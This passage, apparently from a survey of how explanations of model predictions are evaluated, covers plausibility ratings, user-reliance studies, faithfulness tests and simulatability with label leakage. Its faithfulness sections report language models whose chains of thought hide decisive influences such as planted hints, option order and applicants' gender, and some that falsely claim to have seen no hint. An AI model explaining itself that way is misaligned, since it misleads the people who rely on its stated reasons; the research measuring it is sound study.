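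Three people rate each explanation. If they choose "yes", "weak yes" and "weak no", its score is (1 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 2/3. The score for a whole set is the average over its explanations. For the gold explanations in VQA-X, a collection of questions about photographs, 66.3% of the ratings were "yes", 25.1% "weak yes", 4.5% "weak no" and 4.1% "no":

0.663 × 1 + 0.251 × 2/3 + 0.045 × 1/3 + 0.041 × 0 = 0.845

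A generated explanation therefore doesn't need a score near 1 to match a person's. The best model in the 2021 comparison scored 0.715 on VQA-X.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare. *e-ViL* reports 76.2 out of 100 for the gold explanations in e-SNLI-VE, which replaces the premises of e-SNLI with photographs. Majumder and colleagues report 90.6 for gold explanations from the same collection. They also report 84.8 for the gold explanations in CoS-E, although Sun and colleagues counted most of those as adding no background knowledge. Perhaps raters who already know the answer accept a restatement of it as a justification.

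A more serious limitation is that the raters see only explanations for correct predictions. *e-ViL* adopts the simplifying assumption that an explanation is always false when it justifies a wrong answer. The explanation score, S_E, is the average over correct predictions, and the overall score multiplies it by the model's accuracy on the task, S_T:

S_O = S_T × S_E

For the best model on VQA-X, this gives 0.805 × 0.715 = 0.576. The formula prevents a model from ranking first by explaining a few easy cases well. However, it scores every explanation of a wrong answer 0 without anyone reading it, so it can't show how convincing those explanations are. They can be as plausible as any others by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition.

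Two classifiers can have the same S_E and S_O even if their explanations for wrong predictions are not equally convincing. For example, if classifiers A and B each label 80 of 100 inputs correctly, and readers find 64 of each classifier's 80 explanations for those inputs fully convincing and the other 16 worthless, both have an S_E of 0.8 and an S_O of 0.64. These scores stay the same even if readers are convinced by 4 of A's explanations for its 20 wrong predictions and 16 of B's.

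With A, 64 of the 68 convincing explanations belong to correct predictions, so a reader who finds an explanation convincing can raise the probability that the prediction is correct from 80% to 94%. With B, 64 of the 80 convincing explanations belong to correct predictions, so the probability stays at 80%. B is clearly worse for anyone deciding whether to rely on a prediction, even though the two scores are identical.

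### From a convincing explanation to a trusted prediction

The general rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

odds of a correct prediction after being convinced = odds before × P(convinced | correct) / P(convinced | wrong)

For A, a convincing explanation raises the odds that the prediction is correct from 4:1 to 16:1, because A's explanations are four times as likely to convince readers when the prediction is correct as when it is wrong. For B, this ratio is 1, so a convincing explanation does not change the odds. How much a convincing explanation should increase trust in a prediction depends on this ratio, and estimating it requires ratings of explanations for both correct and incorrect predictions.

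Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, compared explanations of correct and wrong predictions. The language model DeepSeek-R1 labeled film reviews, news articles and short descriptions of things such as albums and companies, and explained each label. Patil also trained simple classifiers that assign each word a weight for or against each label. For every text, Patil took up to five of the strongest words on each side and checked which ones the explanation mentioned. For news articles, explanations of correct predictions mentioned 53% of the supporting words and 15% of the contradicting ones, while explanations of wrong predictions mentioned 47% and 25%. The other two kinds of text showed the same pattern.

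This pattern may mean little more than that explanations argue for the label the model chose. As Patil describes it, the scoring measures support relative to the label that the *simple* classifier predicted. If that classifier correctly labels an article "business" and DeepSeek-R1 wrongly labels it "sports", an explanation that argues for "sports" will naturally mention words that count against "business". Contradicting words do seem to cause some errors, since DeepSeek-R1 labeled 87.7% of the news articles correctly after Patil deleted them, compared with 85.4% after random deletions. But a reader who sees only the explanation can't use the pattern to detect errors, because they have no list of contradicting words to check it against.

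In a user study by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), *Show me the evidence*, 208 people assessed eight claims with a fact-checking system that got half of them wrong. Participants saw a claim, the system's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two evidence documents they could open. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the prediction or do more research. One group also read reasons for the verdict, and another read reasons for the system's level of certainty. The control group read only a restatement of the verdict and the certainty.

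One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. The system classified this as false with 31% certainty. According to the reasons for the verdict, the claim distorted a quotation that applied only to badly placed windmills.

Participants used 73% of the correct predictions and 36% of the wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. They rated the reasons for the verdict as more useful than the bare restatement, at 5.12 against 4.70 on a scale from 1 to 7. They also gave lower ratings when the system was wrong. This drop was largest in the control group, whose text contained no reasons, so the ratings probably reflected what participants thought of the verdict rather than of the reasons.

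Readers had access to the evidence, which may be why the explanations did no clear harm. In the control group, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups, so some people evidently read the explanation instead of the evidence. These explanations quoted the evidence, and the researchers had checked and lightly edited them. A less careful explanation would put a reader who skipped the evidence at greater risk.

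In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately gave participants no chance to check the answers they judged. They showed high school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people. Each person judged eight answers and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. One group saw only the answer, while the other four also saw either an argument for it, arguments for and against it, the model's full reasoning trace, or a summary of the trace.

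The table below gives the shares of correct and wrong answers that people accepted in each study. For Palod and colleagues, the figures for wrong answers are calculated from the precision and recall they report. The last column gives the ratio from the formula above, using whether people accepted an answer instead of whether they were convinced.

| Study | Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
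|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Restatement only | 73% | 36% | 2.1 |
| | Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 1.9 |
| | Reasons for the certainty | 71% | 32% | 2.2 |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 61% | 53% | 1.1 |
| | Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 1.3 |
| | Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 1.4 |
| | Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 1.4 |
| | Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 1.2 |

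Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but their results are slightly more favorable to such explanations. Showing people an argument for the answer increased acceptance of correct answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by 5. False trust, their term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest when people saw no explanation, at 47.3%. With only about 200 judgments per group, differences of a few points may be due to chance. The clearest advantage of showing both sides is that people accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than when they saw the answer alone.

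Neither study varied how persuasive the explanations were. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) did so in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, where 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Participants saw GPT-4o's prediction either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Their accuracy did not differ significantly, but explanations made them follow the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made it harder to tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

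According to *Rubrik's Cube*, Jacovi and Goldberg warn that using plausibility as a criterion for good explanations may encourage deception. The warning matters in practice because a developer who selects explanations only for how convincing readers find them has no reason to prefer classifier A to classifier B.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations clearly helped people answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. With the prediction alone, participants agreed with 62.5% of the model's correct answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. With explanations by a language model, they agreed with 89.2% of the correct answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones, which is still less than half.

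The results probably differ because LSAT questions contain most of what a reader needs to check an argument, while the exam problems were too hard for the participants and a student's record isn't enough to tell whether the student will pass. The experiments in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) are consistent with this. Explanations made people rely more on wrong answers, but links to sources reduced this reliance, as did inconsistencies in the explanation when people noticed them. A convincing explanation is therefore better evidence for a prediction when the reader has some way to detect errors.

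Plausible explanations can also mislead a model that takes the place of the human reader. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tests models that grade answers to questions about images. In one set of tests, the models rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when they came without an explanation, but only 57.5% when the answers came with a plainly worded explanation by Grok 4.6.

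## Faithfulness: does it report what decided the prediction?

A convincing explanation can still be unfaithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as accuracy about the reasoning process behind a prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reasoned. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for that judge.

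People can't rate an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing it with a gold explanation doesn't measure faithfulness either, because the model may have used other reasons or predicted another label.

Better decisions by users are also poor evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions. The ratio that measures how much a convincing explanation should raise trust would also be very high, yet every highlight would misstate what the model used.

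### Why faithfulness comes in degrees

In 2020, researchers mostly treated faithfulness as a yes-or-no property and used counterexamples to show that particular methods lacked it. Jacovi and Goldberg expected researchers to keep finding such counterexamples indefinitely. An explanation approximates what the model did, so it loses information and will deviate from the actual process for some inputs. The nine words of the bicycle explanation cannot describe everything that a network with millions of weights computed. If one deviation is enough to fail, every method fails, so the test doesn't help anyone choose between them.

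They therefore proposed grading faithfulness. A grade could apply to a model and a task, since a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering. It could also apply to a group of similar inputs, or even a single input, so that a user could rely on some explanations from a method that is unreliable overall. They challenged other researchers to develop the scale, and most of the tests below are attempts to do so.

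### Naming the influences and depending on the text

Researchers use "faithful" for two different relations between an explanation and a prediction, which Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) separate in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. Explanatory faithfulness means that the explanation reflects how the model decided, so it should name what influenced the prediction. Causal faithfulness also requires that the prediction depend on the explanation text.

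A classifier that answers first and explains afterwards cannot meet the added requirement that the prediction depend on the explanation, though its explanation may still name the right influences. Meeting the requirement doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation either. For example, a classifier could write its explanation first, include the word "requires" whenever the hypothesis contains "people", and then answer "entailment" whenever it finds "requires" in its own text. Deleting the explanation would change the prediction, but a reader of the sentence about bicycle races would not learn that the word "people" had decided it.

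To test whether an answer depends on the explanatory text, researchers alter the text and check whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, for example by adding mistakes or paraphrasing part of the reasoning. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, illustrate the method with a small calculation. A model writes that 3! is 1 × 2 × 3, which is 6. The researcher changes the 6 to an 8 and requests the final answer. A model that still answers 6 has ignored the text. Parcalabescu and Frank also criticize the test for assuming that the model needs its reasoning to get the answer. If the question is easy, the model may be working from the question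 alone.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) applied a stricter test to 12 open reasoning models, planting a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the model's reasoning. An output counted as faithful only if the planted argument changed the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer, and if the reasoning, explanation and answer were consistent with each other both with and without it. The test found 49.7% of outputs unfaithful. Most of these failed because their parts were inconsistent, for instance when the reasoning supported one answer and the model gave another with no reason given. The figure therefore largely measures inconsistency, much of which a reader could detect from the text.

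### What passing a test can establish

Nobody can read a network's reasons from its weights and compare them with an explanation, so researchers test conditions that should hold if the explanation is faithful. A necessary condition is one that every faithful explanation meets, so failing it shows that an explanation is unfaithful. Proving that an explanation is faithful would require a sufficient condition, which only faithful explanations meet, but the known tests offer necessary conditions at best.

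In the bicycle pair, if the race decided the label, changing the premise to "Two men are competing in a chess tournament" should change the prediction. The word-matching classifier passes this test because the change also removes the word "bicycle". It fails only if someone thinks to try a premise in which the men merely talk about a bicycle race, so a classifier that has passed many tests may still fail another.

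Failing a faithfulness test does not always mean an explanation is unfaithful, because the tests rest on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three in the literature, without endorsing them. One is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. On this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two nearly identical inputs with the same label. But suppose a model labels two nearly identical film reviews "positive" because each contains both "superb" and "brilliant". The explanation for one review could mention only "superb" and the explanation for the other only "brilliant", and both would be true but incomplete.

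### Two early tests on T5

Wiegreffe and colleagues designed two tests for models that produce a label and an explanation together. They trained T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, on e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E. They were concerned that a large network might learn to label inputs and to imitate human explanations as two separate skills, making the explanation unrelated to the label.

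The test they call robustness equivalence adds noise to the input and checks whether labels and explanations break down together. It has four steps.

1. T5 represents each input word as a list of numbers. Add a random amount to each number, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ².
2. Count how many predicted labels change.
3. Measure the quality of the new explanations by how much they help a separate trained model find the correct label.
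4. Repeat with a larger σ².

If noise changed the labels while the explanations stayed good, or the reverse, the two could not be closely linked. For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, T5 without noise answered "have fun" and explained that having fun is the only thing people are trying to do. With noise at a variance of 10, it kept the answer and wrote "eating a hamburger with friends is fun". At 20, it produced only scrambled fragments of the question. Across the smaller version of CoS-E, label accuracy fell most steeply between 15 and 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. The other two datasets gave similar results, so T5 passed the test.

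This is weak evidence, because at a variance of 20 T5 could hardly write a sentence, so everything it produced got worse. Two separate networks of the same design, one for labels and one for explanations, would probably also break down at about the same noise level and so pass the test.

Feature importance agreement, the more specific of the two tests, checks whether the input words that matter for the label also matter for the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues ranked the input words by how strongly a tiny change in each would affect the score of the predicted label, and separately by how strongly it would affect the words of the explanation.

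They then masked the top 10%, 20% or 30% of words in the label's ranking, retrained T5 on the masked texts and measured the quality of its explanations. They also masked the top words in the explanation's ranking and measured the accuracy of the labels. On all three datasets, masking the words that mattered for one output damaged the other output more than masking random words did.

So the label and the explanation draw on some of the same words. But almost any process that handles this question would depend on "hamburger" and "friends", so the label and the explanation could still come from two unrelated processes. The test also doesn't check what an explanation asserts. A sentence that gave exactly the wrong account of how "friends" affected the answer would depend on "friends" just as much as a correct one. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe their tests as a necessary sanity check, which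 seems right. Parcalabescu and Frank think even this pass may be partly due to loosely defined thresholds.

### Inserting a word

To test an individual explanation, a researcher must know at least one thing that influenced the prediction. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) create a known influence by inserting a word into the input. If the prediction changes, the word must have had some effect, so they judge the new explanation unfaithful if it doesn't mention the word.

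In one of their examples, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model predicted "neutral" with the explanation "Not all men are tall." When they changed the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit," the prediction became "contradiction," which is sensible because the suit is black. But the new explanation was "A man is not a tall person," which is false and doesn't mention the color that changed the label.

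Atanasova and colleagues trained a second model to propose insertions that would change the prediction, and also tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs. They tested four explanation systems, all built on T5-Base, on three tasks. In one task, ComVE, the classifier has to pick which of two sentences violates common sense. The ranges cover the four systems.

| Dataset | Inputs where an insertion changed the prediction | Share of these with an explanation that left it out | Share of all inputs |
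|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

Atanasova and colleagues stress that these numbers do not estimate how often explanations are unfaithful. They searched for insertions that would expose a failure, and trying more words could have exposed more failures. An insertion can also change the prediction indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the input. An explanation that names that part may be right, but they presume that this is rare. Another possible problem is that an explanation might refer to the inserted word without repeating it, but a manual check of 800 cases found none that did.

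They also applied a version of the sufficiency test to sentences. Many explanations for e-SNLI follow templates such as "X is the same as Y", so X and Y can serve as a new premise and hypothesis. If the explanation contains the model's actual reasons, the new pair should get the original label. One model labeled a pair "neutral", explaining that "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." Given the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat", the same model predicted "entailment". Of all e-SNLI explanations, 8% to 10% failed the test, although fewer than half could be turned into a new pair. On ComVE, where every explanation could be used, 23% to 40% failed.

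### Correlating influence with mention

A model that copies its whole input into every explanation will always pass the insertion test, because it will always mention the inserted word. Explanations are informative only if they mention influential words more often than harmless ones. Siegel and colleagues therefore count the harmless insertions too, and calculate the correlation between a word's influence on the prediction and whether the explanation mentions it.

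They also replaced the yes-or-no measure of influence. If an insertion raises a label's probability from 49% to 51%, the prediction may flip, while a rise from 1% to 49% may leave it unchanged despite being a much larger shift. Their measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the changes in all the labels' probabilities:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(label before) − P(label after)|

In one case the premise was that four horses pull a carriage, and the hypothesis was "The horses are scrawny." Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, assigned probabilities of 0.1% to "entailment", 75.0% to "neutral" and 23.6% to "contradiction". When the premise had "joyous horses", the probabilities were 0.1%, 4.9% and 94.4%. The distance between the two predictions is half of 0 + 70.1 + 70.8 percentage points, or about 0.70. The new explanation was "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny."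 This is poor reasoning, since a thin horse can be happy, but it mentions the word that changed the prediction, which is all that faithfulness requires.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the calculation by returning to a yes-or-no measure of influence, so the test also works for models whose probabilities aren't available. The resulting measure, the Phi-CCT, is named after the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. The Phi-CCT predicts most of the variation in the 2024 measure.

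Suppose a researcher makes 100 insertions, and 20 of them change the prediction.

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The phi coefficient multiplies the two cells where influence and mention agree, subtracts the product of the two cells where they disagree, and divides by the square root of the product of the four totals:

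φ = (15 × 70 − 10 × 5) / √(20 × 80 × 25 × 75) = 1,000 / 1,732 ≈ 0.58

A value of 1 would mean that the model mentions exactly the influential words, and a value of 0 would mean that its mentions carry no information about which words are influential. The original insertion test uses only the top row and gives 15 out of 20, or 75%.

Suppose the model copies nearly all of its input into each explanation and so mentions 95% of inserted words regardless of their effect. It mentions 19 of the 20 influential words and 76 of the 80 harmless ones. Its score on the insertion test rises to 95%, but the numerator of φ becomes 19 × 4 − 76 × 1 = 0. If the model mentions every word, it scores 100% on the insertion test, but the denominator of φ is also zero, and researchers count the correlation as zero. Cheah and colleagues, who later used agreement between influence and mention as a training reward,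 note that a model that never mentions the insertion also gets zero.

The loophole matters with real models. These are the 2024 results for Llama 2 70B when it explained its answers after giving them.

| Dataset | Influential insertions left out | Correlation of influence and mention |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The explanations for ECQA looked the most faithful on the insertion test but were the least faithful by the correlation. The prompt included human-written ECQA explanations as examples, which are long, and the model's imitations repeated large parts of the question. They therefore mentioned most inserted words, whether or not those words influenced the prediction.

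Correlation has its own weakness, because it depends on how rare influential insertions are. In the example above, the explanations mention 75% of influential words and 12.5% of harmless ones. If both rates and the 20 influential insertions stay the same but the number of harmless ones rises from 80 to 800, the explanations mention 100 harmless words and omit 700. φ then falls from 0.58 to 0.28, although the model's behavior hasn't changed. Influential insertions can be this rare in practice. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed the prediction of Qwen 2.5 72B, a model from Alibaba. In such cases, short explanations score better because omitting harmless words raises the correlation.

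Siegel and colleagues solved this by instructing each model to write explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and recording both mention rates at each length. They plotted one rate against the other and took the area under the outermost points. This measure, F-AUROC, runs from 0.5 for uninformative mentions to 1. Calculated from only the example's pair of rates, it would be 0.81 for both the 100 and the 820 insertions.

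Across 75 models from 13 families, all of these measures rose with accuracy on the tasks, and within each family the larger models had a higher F-AUROC. But large models still had clear failures. In one example, the premise is that an older man is sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the man is outdoors. Qwen 2.5 72B gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8% and explained that he could be sweeping inside. With "greyish" inserted before "building", it gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8% and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. Many readers would accept either explanation, but neither indicates that the color of the building could affect the prediction.

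The tests only look for the word, so an absurd sentence containing "greyish" would pass. They also use adjectives and adverbs that nobody has a reason to conceal. Siegel and colleagues warn that on ordinary commonsense tasks, there is little conflict between plausibility and faithfulness when a model is accurate, and that their measures don't distinguish harmless omissions from dangerous ones. If a model selectively leaves out influences that people would disapprove of, tests on ordinary tasks will overestimate its faithfulness.

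### Influences that people would disapprove of

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tests whether a model's chain of thought mentions a feature of the prompt that pushed the model toward a particular answer. The prompts contained multiple-choice questions. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer. In others, the correct option in every worked example was (A).

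The explanations generally did not report what decided the prediction. According to *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), reordering the options changed the answer in up to 36% of cases. The explanations never mentioned the order and justified whatever answer the model had chosen, so a reader who saw only the reasoning would have had no reason to suspect that the prompt had influenced the answer.

The problem persists in more recent models. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later work in which some models trained specifically to reason wrote that they saw no hints in the question, even though a hint had demonstrably influenced the answer. Such a false statement is worse than leaving the hint out of the explanation.

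It is less clear what an omission proves. Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognize the biasing feature, and so shouldn't be expected to report it. If so, the model isn't concealing anything, but its explanation is still unfaithful on the usual definition because it leaves out the decisive influence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is plausible if faithfulness comes in degrees. A hint might make a model examine option (A) first, for example, and the reasoning that follows might then be an accurate but incomplete record. But the argument fails when the stated reasons would not have led to that answer without the hint. Turpin writes in *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain of Thought Prompting*, his own summary of the results, that they don't fully condemn chains of thought,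 because researchers had not yet tried very hard to encourage faithfulness.

Planting a bias only shows whether a model reports that bias. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) looks for influences already present in the question. It works with concepts, such as a person's age, instead of single words, because explanations usually refer to concepts.

In their opening example, the researchers asked GPT-3.5, by then an old OpenAI model, 100 times which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was an intelligent, compassionate 54-year-old man, and Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. The researchers then swapped the genders and left everything else the same.

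| | A is a man, B is a woman | A is a woman, B is a man |
|---|---|---|
| Chose A | 26% | 70% |
| Chose B | 74% | 30% |
| Explanations citing traits or skills | 85% | 83% |
| Explanations citing age | 62% | 72% |
| Explanations citing gender | 0% | 0% |

GPT-3.5 preferred the woman both before and after the swap, but gave different reasons. Before the swap, one explanation for choosing B was that only she had problem-solving skills. Afterward, one explanation for choosing A was that a 54-year-old probably has more experience. Each argument is reasonable, and only comparing them shows that neither fully explains the choice.

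To turn this into a score, Matton and colleagues calculate two numbers for every concept in a question. The causal effect is how far the distribution of answers moves when the concept changes. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For the gender swap it is

0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74) ≈ 0.42

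The other number is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence, averaged over the original and changed questions. For gender it is 0. The faithfulness score for the question is the correlation between the two numbers across all its concepts. The test with inserted words also correlates influence with mention, but here a language model makes the edits and influence is measured differently.

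A single question often has too few concepts for a reliable correlation, so the researchers use a statistical model to pool information across a dataset. They assume that similar concepts have effects of similar size and that each concept can change without affecting the others. The second assumption is easier to satisfy for age and gender than for, say, education and job experience.

The results show how explanations mislead, which a single score cannot do. On a task about social bias, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave explanations that hid the influence of safety measures mentioned in the question and the influence of social bias that earlier work had found. On medical questions, some explanations made misleading claims about which evidence had affected the answer. Siegel and colleagues (2025) mention a similar study of eight language models on hiring, loans and university admissions.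 It found unstated biases about race, gender and religion, and less familiar ones about fluency in Spanish and how formally an applicant wrote.

### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. A faithful explanation reflects the process inside the model, but the tests compare only outputs, so they show whether what the model writes is consistent with what it does. One set of parameters might produce the answer and another a matching explanation. The outputs would then agree even though the explanation did not come from the process that produced the answer.

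They support the argument by running existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. They reason that the results should be similar if the tests all measured faithfulness. The table gives the share of e-SNLI examples that passed each test for two of the models.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a word | 65% | 58% |
| Add a biasing feature | 1% | 100% |
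| Cut the reasoning short | 53% | 0% |
| Replace the reasoning with filler | 57% | 0% |
| Add a mistake to the reasoning | 58% | 0% |
| Reword the reasoning | 47% | 100% |

The scores for Llama 2 7B range from 1% to 65%, but the tests do not all use the same kind of explanation or examine the same relation. The insertion test uses explanations written after the answer, while the others use chains of thought. Llama 2 7B had fairly similar scores, from 47% to 58%, on the four tests that alter the reasoning text.

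GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, is the better evidence for the objection. It got 37% of the labels right, where guessing would get 33%, and its answers hardly changed when the prompt did. The scores of 0% and 100% both reflect this insensitivity. A model that always keeps its answer fails when a mistake should change the answer and passes when rewording should not change it. It also passes the bias test, because the bias has no effect.

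Parcalabescu and Frank propose CC-SHAP, a measure that needs no edits to the input. It uses Shapley values, which estimate how much each input word contributes to an output by comparing the output with and without that word across many combinations of the other words. They calculate the contributions to the answer and to the explanation, then compare the two patterns on a scale from −1 to 1. On e-SNLI, for explanations written after the answer, Llama 2 7B scored −0.11 and its chat version 0.13. The measure is similar to feature importance agreement and has the same limitation, because the same words can matter to an answer and to a false account of it. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that it also measures self-consistency, and they consider measuring faithfulness an unsolved problem.

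Siegel and colleagues reply that an intervention does reveal something about the model's reasoning process. If inserting a word changes the label probabilities, the process depends on that word in that context, and an explanation may or may not reflect this dependence. They add that looking inside a model doesn't guarantee a better test. One method searched a model's internal activity for signs of knowledge that an answer was untrue, but later work found that it often picked up unrelated features.

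Each side is right about a different question. Inserting "greyish" shows that the word affected Qwen's prediction, but not how, and an explanation that mentioned the word could still misstate its role. The outputs are enough to find out *whether* gender affects a hiring recommendation, but not what steps led from the word to the label. The dispute matters little when an explanation fails a self-consistency test, since Parcalabescu and Frank agree that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness. GPT-3.5's explanations about the nurses are unfaithful on either view.

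### What to make of metrics that disagree

No test of faithfulness is sufficient, and work from 2026 suggests that different tests agree only in part. Dhaini and colleagues ranked models' self-explanations with two recent faithfulness metrics and used the highest-ranked ones as examples in prompts. The metrics could disagree substantially, so the choice of metric affected which explanations were used and how much they helped. On average, selecting for faithfulness improved results slightly, but it made them worse for some combinations of metric, task and model.

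Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, found more agreement between contextual metrics, which alter the reasoning text in the prompt, and parametric ones, which concern the knowledge in the model's weights. Optimizing a model for a contextual metric also improved its parametric faithfulness in 40 of 48 cases. Optimizing for a parametric metric improved contextual scores in 24 of 30 cases on one set of questions and 23 of 25 on another. The two kinds of metric evidently have something in common, but the size of the improvement varied a great deal, so a gain on one metric is a poor guide to the size of the gain on another.

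The choice of test can even reverse a general conclusion, so "larger models are more faithful" is too broad a summary of the evidence. The 2025 study of 75 models found that faithfulness rises with accuracy and, within a family, with size. Han and colleagues found that extra parameters did not reliably improve faithfulness, and that accuracy had only a weak and statistically insignificant link to it once they accounted for the model and the task. Parcalabescu and Frank could neither detect nor rule out an effect of size. These results don't necessarily conflict, because mentioning an inserted adjective is a different ability from following one's own reasoning after someone has tampered with it. The 2025 study also did not include mathematics or code, where Han and colleagues saw the most failures.

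Agreement among metrics doesn't show which one is right, because several could share the same flaw. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) describes a more direct check, which edits a model's knowledge to create two versions, one in which Berlin is the capital of France and one in which London is. Both versions should answer "No" to the same question, but for different reasons. The explanation "because Berlin is the capital of France" should then be faithful for one version and unfaithful for the other, and a good metric should distinguish the two cases. If the edits worked as intended, this provides a known answer, which other comparisons lack. The explanation also has to cite something that differs between the versions. If both still represent a place as a city and only one represents it as a capital, an explanation that mentions only the city is faithful to both, and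 no metric should separate them.

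## Simulatability: does it help predict the model?

Someone who knows why a model gave one answer should be able to predict its answers to related inputs. Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer, who may be a person or another model, predict the model's output. Researchers can measure it by comparing the observer's guesses with the model's answers, without knowing how the model works internally.

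Insertion tests only check that an explanation contains a word, but an observer has to use what the explanation asserts to predict the classifier's label. A reader of the explanation "Competing in a bicycle race requires men riding bikes" should expect the label "neutral" if the premise becomes "Two men are talking about a bicycle race". The word-matching classifier would still output "entailment", so its explanation would lead the reader to a wrong prediction.

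### Label leakage

In the simplest test, an observer sees an input and its explanation and guesses which label the model chose. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe two ways to pass this test with a worthless explanation. The observer may be able to guess the label from the input alone, or the explanation may give the label away, which they call label leakage. For example, one of their questions is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to, and the options are passing out, death and exhaustion. The explanation, "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", gives away the model's answer whatever the model's reasons were.

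Hase and colleagues used a trained T5 model as the observer. They counted an explanation as leaking if the observer could name the label from the explanation without the input. By this standard, about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E leak, and about 97% of those in e-SNLI. They don't consider this a fault, since a good reason usually points to the answer, so their score controls for leakage instead of penalizing it. An explanation has a gain of 1 if the observer is right only with it, −1 if the observer is right only without it, and 0 otherwise. The leakage-adjusted score gives equal weight to the two kinds of explanation:

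LAS = ½ × (average gain of leaking explanations + average gain of non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy by 20 points, while the other 10 lower it by 30. Accuracy over all 100 rises by 15 points, but the adjusted score weights the two groups equally, so it is (20 − 30) / 2 = −5. Results were similar for a T5 model that produced its explanations without conditioning them on its labels. The observer predicted 93.7% of the model's e-SNLI labels correctly, but the adjusted score was −15.8 because the non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the observer. Human explanations scored 4.3 on the same data. A drawback of equal weighting is that when 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% determine half the score.

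Crowd workers also rated the explanations, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the label. Readers seem to prefer explanations that point clearly to the answer, which is another reason not to treat plausibility as a sign of faithfulness.

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) point out in *FRAME* that if the observer predicts the label for the same input, the ideal "explanation" is the label itself. They require a good metric of this kind to give the bare label its highest score. Such a metric measures whether the explanation is consistent with the label. Researchers can interpret it as faithfulness only if they also assume that the observer reasons much as the model does.

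### Asking about a different input

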